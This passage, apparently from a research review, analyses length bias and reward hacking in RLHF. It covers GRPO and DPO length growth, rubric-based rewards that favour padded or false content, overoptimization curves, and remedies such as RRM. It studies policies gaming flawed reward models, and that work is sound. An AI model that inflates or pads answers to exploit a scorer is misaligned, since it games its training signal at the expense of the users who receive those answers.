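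The other rows fit less well. Adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation on RLCD, but the answers grew longer. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on low-confidence pairs had nearly the original correlation, yet its policy's answers grew by only 41 tokens instead of 130.

One reason may be that correlation measures how consistently scores rise with length, not how steeply. Halving all of a reward model's scores would leave the correlation unchanged but halve the incentive to write more, relative to the KL penalty. To predict how much a policy will lengthen its answers, researchers would need to know how many points an extra token adds. Each row is also a single run, and PPO results vary between runs.

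### Length growth in 2026

The problem persists with newer models and algorithms. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 chat models against a recent Skywork reward model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm, which is related to PPO, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

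After 400 training steps, the eight-billion-parameter model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of difficult chat requests, had grown from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, but that score is not corrected for length. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose only from 50.2 to 53.5. For the four-billion-parameter model, that score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993.

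*One Bias After Another* found that Skywork reward models penalised padded arithmetic solutions, yet the policy trained against one doubled the length of its responses. This suggests that the penalty does not carry over from arithmetic to general conversation.

The extra length was also unnecessary. Li and colleagues trained the same models again with each reward multiplied by a factor that shrinks slightly for longer answers:

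$$\hat R(y) = R(y)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\text{length}(y)/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers in the group. The eight-billion-parameter model now averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8. For chat, $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length.

Surprisingly, such a small penalty prevented the doubling. The reward was compressed into the range from 0 to 1, and after some training most answers may have scored close to 1. If so, much of the extra length added almost nothing to the reward. Tiny differences in reward can still cause large changes in the policy, because GRPO divides them by their spread within the group.

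This comparison can't show where the growth came from, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* also shortened answers by subtracting a length penalty during GRPO, but such a penalty counteracts growth from any cause.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) isolated the scorer more effectively. Its scorer is a logistic classifier trained on examples of good answers instead of preference pairs. It distinguishes GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's own using eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. The reward is the log of the probability that GPT-5.1 wrote the answer.

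They ran the same algorithm twice, each time starting from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had already fine-tuned on the GPT-5.1 answers. They kept the scorer frozen in one run and refitted it on the policy's recent answers throughout the other.

| Scorer | Length at the start of training | Length at the end | Wins against the original Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 tokens | 1,480 tokens | 58.1% |
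| Refitted | 553 tokens | 648 tokens | 85.8% |

The GPT-5.1 answers averaged only 532 tokens, but the frozen scorer put positive weight on length and on its square. By the end, it scored a random answer from the policy above a random GPT-5.1 answer about 92% of the time. Refitting the scorer corrected this, because very long answers now came mostly from the policy, so extreme length became evidence that GPT-5.1 had not written the answer.

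When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the policy trained against a frozen scorer won 83.7% of its comparisons, nearly as many as with refitting. So the length feature accounts for most of the harm from freezing the scorer. However, policies do not always exploit a frozen scorer that includes length in this way. The large growth in length did not occur when training started from the original Qwen model, without fine-tuning on the GPT-5.1 answers.

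### Other causes of longer answers

Several things besides a shortcut in the reward model can make answers longer. Each should produce a different result when researchers change one part of training and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| A learned shortcut | Padding raises an answer's score, and a reward model that ignores padding stops the growth under the same algorithm |
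| Dividing the loss by answer length | Growth is concentrated in low-scoring answers and shrinks without the division, under the same reward |
| DPO's sum over tokens | Averaging over tokens stops the growth on the same preference pairs |
| A rubric that mostly asks for content | Longer answers meet more criteria even when a careful judge applies the rubric, and criteria against padding stop the growth |
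| Reasoning that needs the space | Accuracy falls when researchers limit the length |

### Dividing the loss by length

GRPO gives every answer $y_i$ an advantage $A_i$, which is positive if its reward is above the average of its group and negative if it is below. In the standard version, the algorithm spreads this advantage evenly over the answer's tokens. Leaving aside a rule that limits the size of each step, the update for a group of $G$ answers is

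$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If a wrong answer's advantage of −1 is divided evenly among its tokens, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by making it longer. Among correct answers, shorter ones get more credit per token.

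In one experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems without a learned reward model. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards prevented this continued growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. Answers still grew somewhat in both versions while the reward was rising, so the division was not the only cause.

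Related work disagrees about the size of the effect. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that it should be greatest on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than from correct ones alone. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO, because good and bad answers roughly balance in each step. It considers the bias more serious in GSPO, a variant that limits updates per answer instead of per token.

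Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula does not contain it. One of them is TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used. Li and colleagues used another, veRL, for their chat models. The reward model may therefore not have caused all of the growth in length in either of these older studies.

The division probably isn't the main cause of the growth that Singhal and colleagues saw. It lengthens bad answers and shortens good ones. If scores are unrelated to length, the effects of above-average and below-average answers of any given length cancel out, so the division doesn't make answers longer overall. That would require scores that rise with length. The shorter answers from the balanced Stack Exchange data support this, assuming that run used the same PPO code.

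It is harder to estimate how much the division adds when a reward model already favours length. Singhal and colleagues kept the division the same when they changed the reward model. Liu and colleagues did change the division, but their reward only checked the final answer. An experiment that varied both the reward model and the division would separate their contributions.

### Summing over tokens in DPO

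DPO has no separate reward model, but it still lengthens answers. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, it raised the average from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The preference pairs were the same as before, so the policy could have learned the shortcut directly from them. But DPO's formula provides another explanation, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

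$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer of 300 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.6, and one of 100 tokens has 0.2. That gap gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred, solely because it has more tokens.

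*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that summing the implicit reward over tokens makes DPO overestimate the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimate it when it is shorter. As a result, the policy learns more from long, plausible answers than from short, sound ones. At the start of training, every term in the sum is zero, so the longer answer has no bonus yet, but its extra tokens can still give it more influence on the update.

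*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured how implicit reward varied with length. The two had little or no correlation on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained policies' own answers. The paper attributes this to exploitation outside the training data. As with the summaries that Rafailov and colleagues studied, some of the correlation may arise because implicit reward is a sum with more terms for longer answers.

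*Limite 1B* (2026) uses a simple remedy, dividing the sum by the number of tokens. In the example above, both answers would then have the same implicit reward. If a policy trained this way still wrote longer answers, the preference data would be a more likely cause than the sum.

### Rubrics that mostly ask for content

For questions without a single correct answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Even if the model applies the rubric perfectly, the criteria as written can reward length.

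In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to criteria that assess whether a claim is true or penalise unwanted content.

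Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. On the medical questions, three strong language models preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

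A weak judge makes the problem worse. In the medical run judged by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the three strong models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The results on conciseness and correctness come from the run with the better judge, so judging errors are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence criteria and length as a correlation because they did not train with reweighted rubrics.

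Training with rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on 402 prompts with expert-written criteria that check whether a model follows complex instructions. Answers got 33% shorter, from 1,097 tokens to 733, and the rubric score rose. Many of the improvements were in style, phrasing and format, which a model can often improve without adding content.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank to almost nothing under standard GRPO with a reward for the outcome alone, but grew without limit when the reward used a rubric for the reasoning and had no length penalty. This is further evidence that the reward has more influence than the optimiser on whether answers grow, even when the reward isn't a model trained on preferences.

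### Reasoning that needs the space

Models that reason before answering may write more because the extra steps help them solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, again with a reward for correct answers and no reward model. They compared ordinary GRPO with two alternatives, one that limited answers to about 4,000 tokens in training and one that used their own rescaled reward.

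| Training | AIME 2024: score | AIME 2024: tokens | MATH500: score | MATH500: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| GRPO with a 4,000-token limit | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Rescaled reward | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The limit lowered the model's score by 8.5 points on the hard competition problems of AIME, which means that much of the long reasoning was useful. On the easier problems of MATH500, it removed three quarters of the tokens and lowered the score by less than a point. The rescaled reward did better than ordinary GRPO on both tests with far fewer tokens, so some of the length was unnecessary even on AIME.

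GRPO also had opposite effects on the length of a seven-billion-parameter model's answers to hard and easy problems. On AIME, the answers shrank from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 and the score rose from 52.4 to 57.1. On the easier MATH500, the answers grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 and the score stayed at 92.1. The extra tokens weren't useful reasoning, and they didn't come from a reward model's shortcut, because the reward only checked the final answer. The division by length could have contributed, but so could the reward, since it didn't favor shorter answers.

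It is harder to run this test on conversation, where no answer key shows whether a shorter reply is worse.

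## Is exploiting length an in-distribution failure or an off-distribution one?

A policy that learns to write long answers for a high score may be exploiting an in-distribution failure, in which the reward model overrates length even in answers like those in its training data. The failure may instead be off-distribution, in which case the reward model scores such answers well and its errors grow as the policy's answers become less like them. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy would prevent off-distribution errors, but it would only limit the harm from a reward model that overrates length everywhere.

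### Quality rises and then falls

The best-known evidence for the off-distribution account comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with scores from a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised against the proxies using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

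The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results at 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

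Gao and colleagues explain these curves with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They draw on a classification of its effects by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), and use length to illustrate two of them:

- In a regressional effect, the proxy is true quality plus noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise.
- In an extremal effect, a relation that holds in the training data breaks down beyond it. If longer answers are always better in the data, the proxy learns that longer is better without limit.
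- In a causal effect, length and quality share a cause, such as how informative the writer was. Longer answers tend to be better, but lengthening an answer doesn't improve it.

They expect extremal effects to be the main reason for the fall, which would make it an off-distribution failure. They also mention that, in other experiments in the same setting, optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

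The best-of-n results fit this explanation less well than they seem to. Best-of-n can only return answers that the initial policy generated, and the training pairs also consisted of that policy's answers. The overrated answers were therefore rare in the training distribution rather than outside it. With $n = 1{,}000$, the selected answer is typically a one-in-a-thousand answer to its prompt, and about 180 of the 180,000 answers in the training pairs would be that unusual.

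*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same curve in policies trained on rewards from rubrics, where there is no preference data to drift away from. In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A rise and fall in the gold score is therefore not enough to show that a policy has left the range of a reward model's training data.

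### Why noise is not enough

If the proxy $r$ is true quality $q$ plus independent noise $z$, and both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q)+\text{Var}(z)}\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

When the noise varies as much as quality does, half of every point gained on the proxy is real improvement. More noise reduces the real share, but a higher score still means higher quality, however far optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues point out that this model predicts slower gains but no decline, so something else must have caused the fall they measured.

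In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result for policies trained with a KL penalty. It depends on whether the distributions have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than any exponential decline would allow. If the reward model's error is independent of quality, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get an enormous average reward by very rarely giving an answer with an extreme error. This adds almost no KL divergence and leaves quality about where it started.

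Length bias is unlikely to work through heavy tails, because the maximum length of an answer caps the reward it can get from length. Kwa and colleagues also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores were roughly normally distributed.

A useless cue doesn't lower quality either. In the causal case, some of the policy's optimization goes into length that doesn't affect quality, so quality grows more slowly, just as it does with noise. Quality can fall only if the error isn't independent of it. Extra length must at some point make answers worse, for example by burying the main point or adding false claims, while the reward model continues to reward it. Kwa and colleagues accept that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice.

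The shape of the curve also depends on which answers the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. One faulty scorer gives its highest scores to two poor answers that the initial policy writes 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. True quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the policy shifts towards better answers, then falls as it shifts to the two poor ones. Another faulty scorer overrates a worthless answer that the initial policy writes half the time, and quality falls from the start.

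Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that the reward model's worst errors were on answers that the initial policy rarely wrote. But rare answers can still be in the training data. If the policy writes an answer 0.5% of the time, a dataset of 100,000 of its answers would include about 500 copies.

### A gold standard that may share the shortcut

A gold model trained on human preferences may also have length bias. Suppose readers gain nothing from an extra token, but the gold model adds 0.002 points for it and the proxy adds 0.003. The experiment would then count two thirds of the proxy's reward for length as real improvement. If the proxy copied the gold model's preference exactly, the experiment would miss the bias entirely, because longer answers would raise both scores.

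Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Their experiment can detect length bias that the proxy introduces during training, but not bias already in the labels. A preference for length that both models share cannot cause the fall in the gold score, so these curves are weak evidence about length in either direction.

A larger gold model is not necessarily safe from hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also used a large reward model as the true reward in a chatbot experiment. They did not train a policy on it directly, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. It probably judges content better than one with six billion, but they too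 leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Three scorers for Sudoku

Pang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations in a reward model's training data from inputs that the data never covered. They experimented with Sudoku, which avoids the problem of finding a gold standard because anyone can check whether a grid is valid. They trained three reward models, each on data with a different flaw, and then trained a generator against each one.

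| Flaw in the scorer's training data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Result of training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, labelled valid | 99.3% | About 85% of grids end in 7 and fewer than 15% are valid |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number among the last nine generated | 99.9% | Early in training, 92.8% of grids without such a repeat are invalid |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | Fewer than 10% of grids are valid |

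The first scorer had learned a mistake in its labels. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tested it on. This hardly affected its score on the held-out test, because such grids made up only 0.05% of the data.

The second scorer had correct labels. In its training data, 99.9% of the invalid grids contained a repeat, so a grid without one was almost certainly valid. The generator soon learned to avoid repeats but still broke the other rules of Sudoku, and only about 7% of its grids without a repeat were valid. The scorer's training data included about 200 invalid grids without a repeat, but they were too rare to affect what it learned.

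The third scorer wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, like those in its training data, and 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits, which its training data did not cover.

Pang and colleagues found both kinds of failure outside Sudoku. In one experiment, they trained a scorer on translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and after training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. Ellipses had appeared in the scorer's training data, so this failure came from a spurious correlation.

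In another experiment, a classifier judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but the trained policy wrote summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. A nearly empty summary contains nothing unfaithful. In this case the policy did exploit length outside the range of the data, but by writing less.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

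Rafailov and colleagues describe the same division as the two prevailing explanations of overoptimization. Either the reward model gives high scores to poor answers outside its training data, or it has learned spurious correlations that make it prefer the wrong behaviour. They then looked for overoptimization in DPO, which never uses a reward model to score new answers.

Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries from DPO models also got better and then worse as the models moved away from the reference policy. With a weak KL penalty, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The researchers attribute this decline to the loss, which constrains only the answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with each preferred once. The loss is lowest when the model treats these two answers equally.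 A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which does not appear in the data.

This failure is off-distribution, but it isn't specific to length. Rafailov and colleagues also penalised length during DPO, and quality still rose and then fell, so the models must have been getting worse in other ways too.

Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward when a strong KL penalty kept the model near the reference policy. If reliance on length came from drifting too far from that policy, it should have been weakest under a strong penalty. They do suggest, however, that this reliance may later cause problems off-distribution.

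### Longer answers at a small distance

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The reward model gives 0.002 points per token regardless of content, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each length $\ell$ by a factor proportional to $e^{0.002\,\ell/0.1}$. This moves the mean and leaves the spread as it was:

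$$\text{shift} = \frac{0.002}{0.1}\times 60^2 = 72 \text{ tokens}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{72^2}{2\times 60^2} = 0.72 \text{ nats}$$

The average answer grows from 200 to 272 tokens, and about one in nine of the reference policy's answers were already longer than that. The bias behind this growth is slight. An extra 72 tokens raise the reward by 0.144 points, which gives the longer of two otherwise equal answers a 53.6% chance of being preferred.

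With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the mean length rises by 180 tokens to 380, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.5 nats. The reference policy exceeded that length only about once in 740 answers. If a preference dataset the size of WebGPT had the reference policy's distribution of lengths, about 4,500 of its 39,200 answers would be longer than 272 tokens, but only about 53 would be longer than 380.

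Quality can fall even at the smaller distance. Suppose quality depends only on length, peaks at 230 tokens, and drops with the square of the difference from 230. A reward model that has learned only that longer is better still ranks 76% of pairs of reference answers correctly, because it is right whenever the two lengths average less than 230.

As training lengthens the answers, their average quality improves until the mean length reaches 230 tokens. Quality returns to its starting level at a mean of 260 tokens and is below it at 272. The reward model now ranks only 16% of pairs correctly among the trained policy's answers. The change in quality has the form $d(a - bd)$, the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

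In this example, the reward model was already wrong about 24% of ordinary pairs, and the policy moved to the lengths where those errors occurred. The failure didn't require a new kind of answer.

The optimal policy changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the score, so answers to the same prompt with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. The average quality at each score is therefore the same as under the reference policy. This also holds for best-of-n. With either method, quality can decline only if some of the reference policy's highest-scoring answers are worse than answers that scored lower. A large enough sample from the reference policy would reveal this before training.

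Real training doesn't have to follow this rule, because PPO might learn a kind of padding that the reference policy almost never writes. Gao and colleagues found only mixed signs of this. At the same proxy score, PPO's gold score was lower than best-of-n's at first but later reached a higher peak. If PPO had learned a new type of overrated answer, its gold score should have stayed lower.

### Distance from what?

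Laidlaw and colleagues define proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. A score is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with true quality over the base policy's answers. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true quality than the base policy. By this definition, answers that grew longer without getting worse would not count as reward hacking.

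They prove that a proxy of this kind is safe close to the base policy. Write $\Delta_r$ for the gain in score and $\Delta_R$ for the gain in true quality, both in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta_R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_r - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance. It takes the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averages this over the new policy's answers, and subtracts one. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy favours answers that used to be rare. In the length example, $\chi^2$ is about 3.2 when the mean is 272 tokens and about 8,100 when it is 380.

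If the correlation between length and quality is 0.3, the formula guarantees an improvement in quality as long as the mean length rises by no more than about 26 tokens. A guarantee for the full 72 tokens would require a correlation of at least 0.74. Quality may still improve beyond these limits, because the bound covers the worst case. The theorem shows that the off-distribution account is partly right, since even a crude preference for length is harmless over a short enough distance, provided that longer answers are better on average and the policy only changes how often it writes each answer.

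In a chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when they trained a policy without any penalty. It rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a $\chi^2$ penalty. They describe hacking as a move to out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour that is unlikely under the base policy. Such behaviour may still appear in the preference data.

The two baselines are the same when the reference policy wrote the answers in the preference data, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues. Elsewhere they can differ a great deal. The runs by Singhal and colleagues had these average lengths in tokens:

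| Dataset | Answers in the preference data | Policy before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange | 236 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 |

On WebGPT, the reference policy's answers were shorter than those in the preference data, so training at first brought them closer to the data's average length. On RLCD, the policy's answers were already longer than the data's before training, which increased them to about twice the data's average length.

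The WebGPT run limited answers to 156 tokens while training the policy, so the reward model never scored one as long as the average answer in its own training data. The policy still learned to write longer answers, so the cause cannot have been rewards for lengths that the data didn't cover. The answers may have been unusual in other ways, however, since those that reached the limit were cut off before they ended.

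A length can also be common in a dataset but rare for a particular prompt. Many preference pairs contain 250-token answers, but few of those answers respond to a question that needs one sentence. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a length correction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests when the researchers pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation after the correction was negative and larger in magnitude than before for three of four leading reward models. A policy in training chooses among answers to one prompt, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to what it will exploit.

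KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a policy exploits the reward model's errors. In another of Wahi's examples, a scorer overrates one of three equally common answers, and the direction of the policy's shift matters more than its size. A shift of 0.013 nats towards that answer raises the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.40, while a shift of 0.28 nats away from it lowers the overestimate to 0.15.

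Aouad and colleagues estimate how much distance a preference dataset can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $p$ the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, as the theory predicts. Because of the logarithm, extra data extend the useful distance very slowly. But the 0.72 nats in the length example are well within it, since a single relevant comparison would support them.

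The theory doesn't account for shortcuts, though. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a reward model has no features from which to learn a wrong general rule. Aouad and colleagues' proof also uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons, so optimising the score never reduces quality on average. A shortcut can make quality fall at a distance where this theory would still predict improvement.

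### When a shortcut fails

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails only when conditions change, so taken literally it cannot fail in-distribution. But optimisation itself changes the conditions. The policy writes more of the answers that the reward model overrates, and length stops correlating with quality, even if each of those answers could have appeared in the training data.

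"Off-distribution" therefore covers at least two different changes, and neither includes mistakes that the reward model makes before the policy changes at all.

| Type of failure | What happens | Example with length |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary pairs | The reward model prefers the worse of two answers like those in its training data | A rambling answer scores higher than a good short one |
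| Correlation shift | The policy writes familiar kinds of answers, but among them the cue has a different relation to quality | Most answers are now past the length at which more words help |
| Support shift | The policy writes answers unlike any in the training data | Answers are several times longer than the longest training example |

The Sudoku scorers illustrate all three types, in the order of the table. Errors on ordinary pairs and correlation shift often occur together. In the example with an ideal length of 230 tokens, the reward model misjudged 24% of pairs before training and 84% afterwards, making the same kind of mistake both times.

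As Wahi notes, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so no answer is strictly outside the reference policy's support. For a reward model, support shift therefore has to mean that the training data contained too few similar answers to have much effect on what the model learned. This makes the boundary between support shift and correlation shift a matter of degree. For example, the second Sudoku scorer's data included about 200 counterexamples, but these were too few to correct it.

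Most of the direct evidence on length bias fits the first two types. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models were confidently wrong on training pairs where the shorter answer had won, before any policy was involved. The WebGPT policy learned to write more without earning a reward for any unusual length. When they used a stronger KL penalty to keep that policy closer to the reference, its gain was smaller, but length still accounted for most of it.

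Support shift is harder to rule out for the newest models. Answers from the chat model that Li, Lou and colleagues trained in 2026 grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. In Skywork-Preference-80K, an older preference dataset, prompt and answer together average between 600 and 710 tokens. Their reward model may have learned from longer examples, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a policy whose answers are already longer on average than those in the preference data can easily reach lengths that no rater has judged.

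Geirhos and colleagues suggest checking for a change in distribution by training a classifier to tell the two sets of data apart. This would detect a change between the preference data and a policy's answers, but not identify its type. Comparing answers of equal length would be more informative. Researchers could match long answers that the reference policy wrote before training with equally long answers from the trained policy, and ask people to judge both sets. If the reward model overrates the two sets equally, it was already wrong about ordinary long answers. If it overrates only the trained policy's answers, the policy has learned to add length without the quality that used to come with it.

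Collecting new labels during training would be another test. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with new comparisons of the current policy's answers, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This would reduce the loss they attribute to extremal effects but not the regressional loss. The calculation also assumes that the new labels are correct, but raters who favour length would make the same mistake on the new pairs, and the reward model would learn it again.

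## Do remedies for shortcut learning work on reward models?

If length bias is a learned shortcut, methods designed against shortcuts should reduce it without making the reward model less accurate. If length is a proxy for quality that the model cannot detect, removing it should reduce accuracy, as it did in the worked example where length had a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Researchers have tried changing the preference data, changing how the reward model trains, and correcting its scores afterwards. Nearly all of these remedies weaken the preference for length, and accuracy on benchmarks usually stays about the same or improves, but it is less clear why they work.

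### Mixing answers across prompts

Both answers in a preference pair normally address the same prompt, so a reward model can identify many of the preferred answers without using the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, attribute a wide range of shortcuts to this. They distinguish how well an answer serves its prompt from "context-free artifacts", such as length, bold text and stock opening phrases, which can be detected from the answers alone.

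Their remedy adds pairs in which artifacts cannot predict the label. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and the four answers to two other prompts chosen at random. Six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original pair, and simple rules supply labels for the other 14:

- In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt. That answer wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt. These count as ties, so the model should give each answer a 50% chance.

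So if the question is about boiling eggs, a ten-word answer beats a 300-word essay on tax law, and the essay ties with a one-line joke. Nobody has to list the shortcuts beforehand. Singhal and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale when they added mismatched pairs to their data.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs, in which the longer answer won about 60% of the time. They ran an ordinary reward model on half of the possible new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, because most of the new pairs would have been too easy to be useful for training. This brought the total to 2.4 million. By these figures, the ordinary model was off by that much on about a third of the new pairs it scored.

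They then used each reward model to choose the best of several answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and to label pairs for DPO. The table gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and the average answer length in characters.

| Use of the reward model | Ordinary: win rate | Ordinary: length | RRM: win rate | RRM: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% | 3,072 | 47.7% | 1,770 |
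| Best of 64 | 40.5% | 2,992 | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% | 2,416 | 52.5% | 1,723 |

In the best-of-n rows, both reward models chose among answers from the same policy, so the difference in length comes entirely from their choices. Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. RRM then chose answers with that phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

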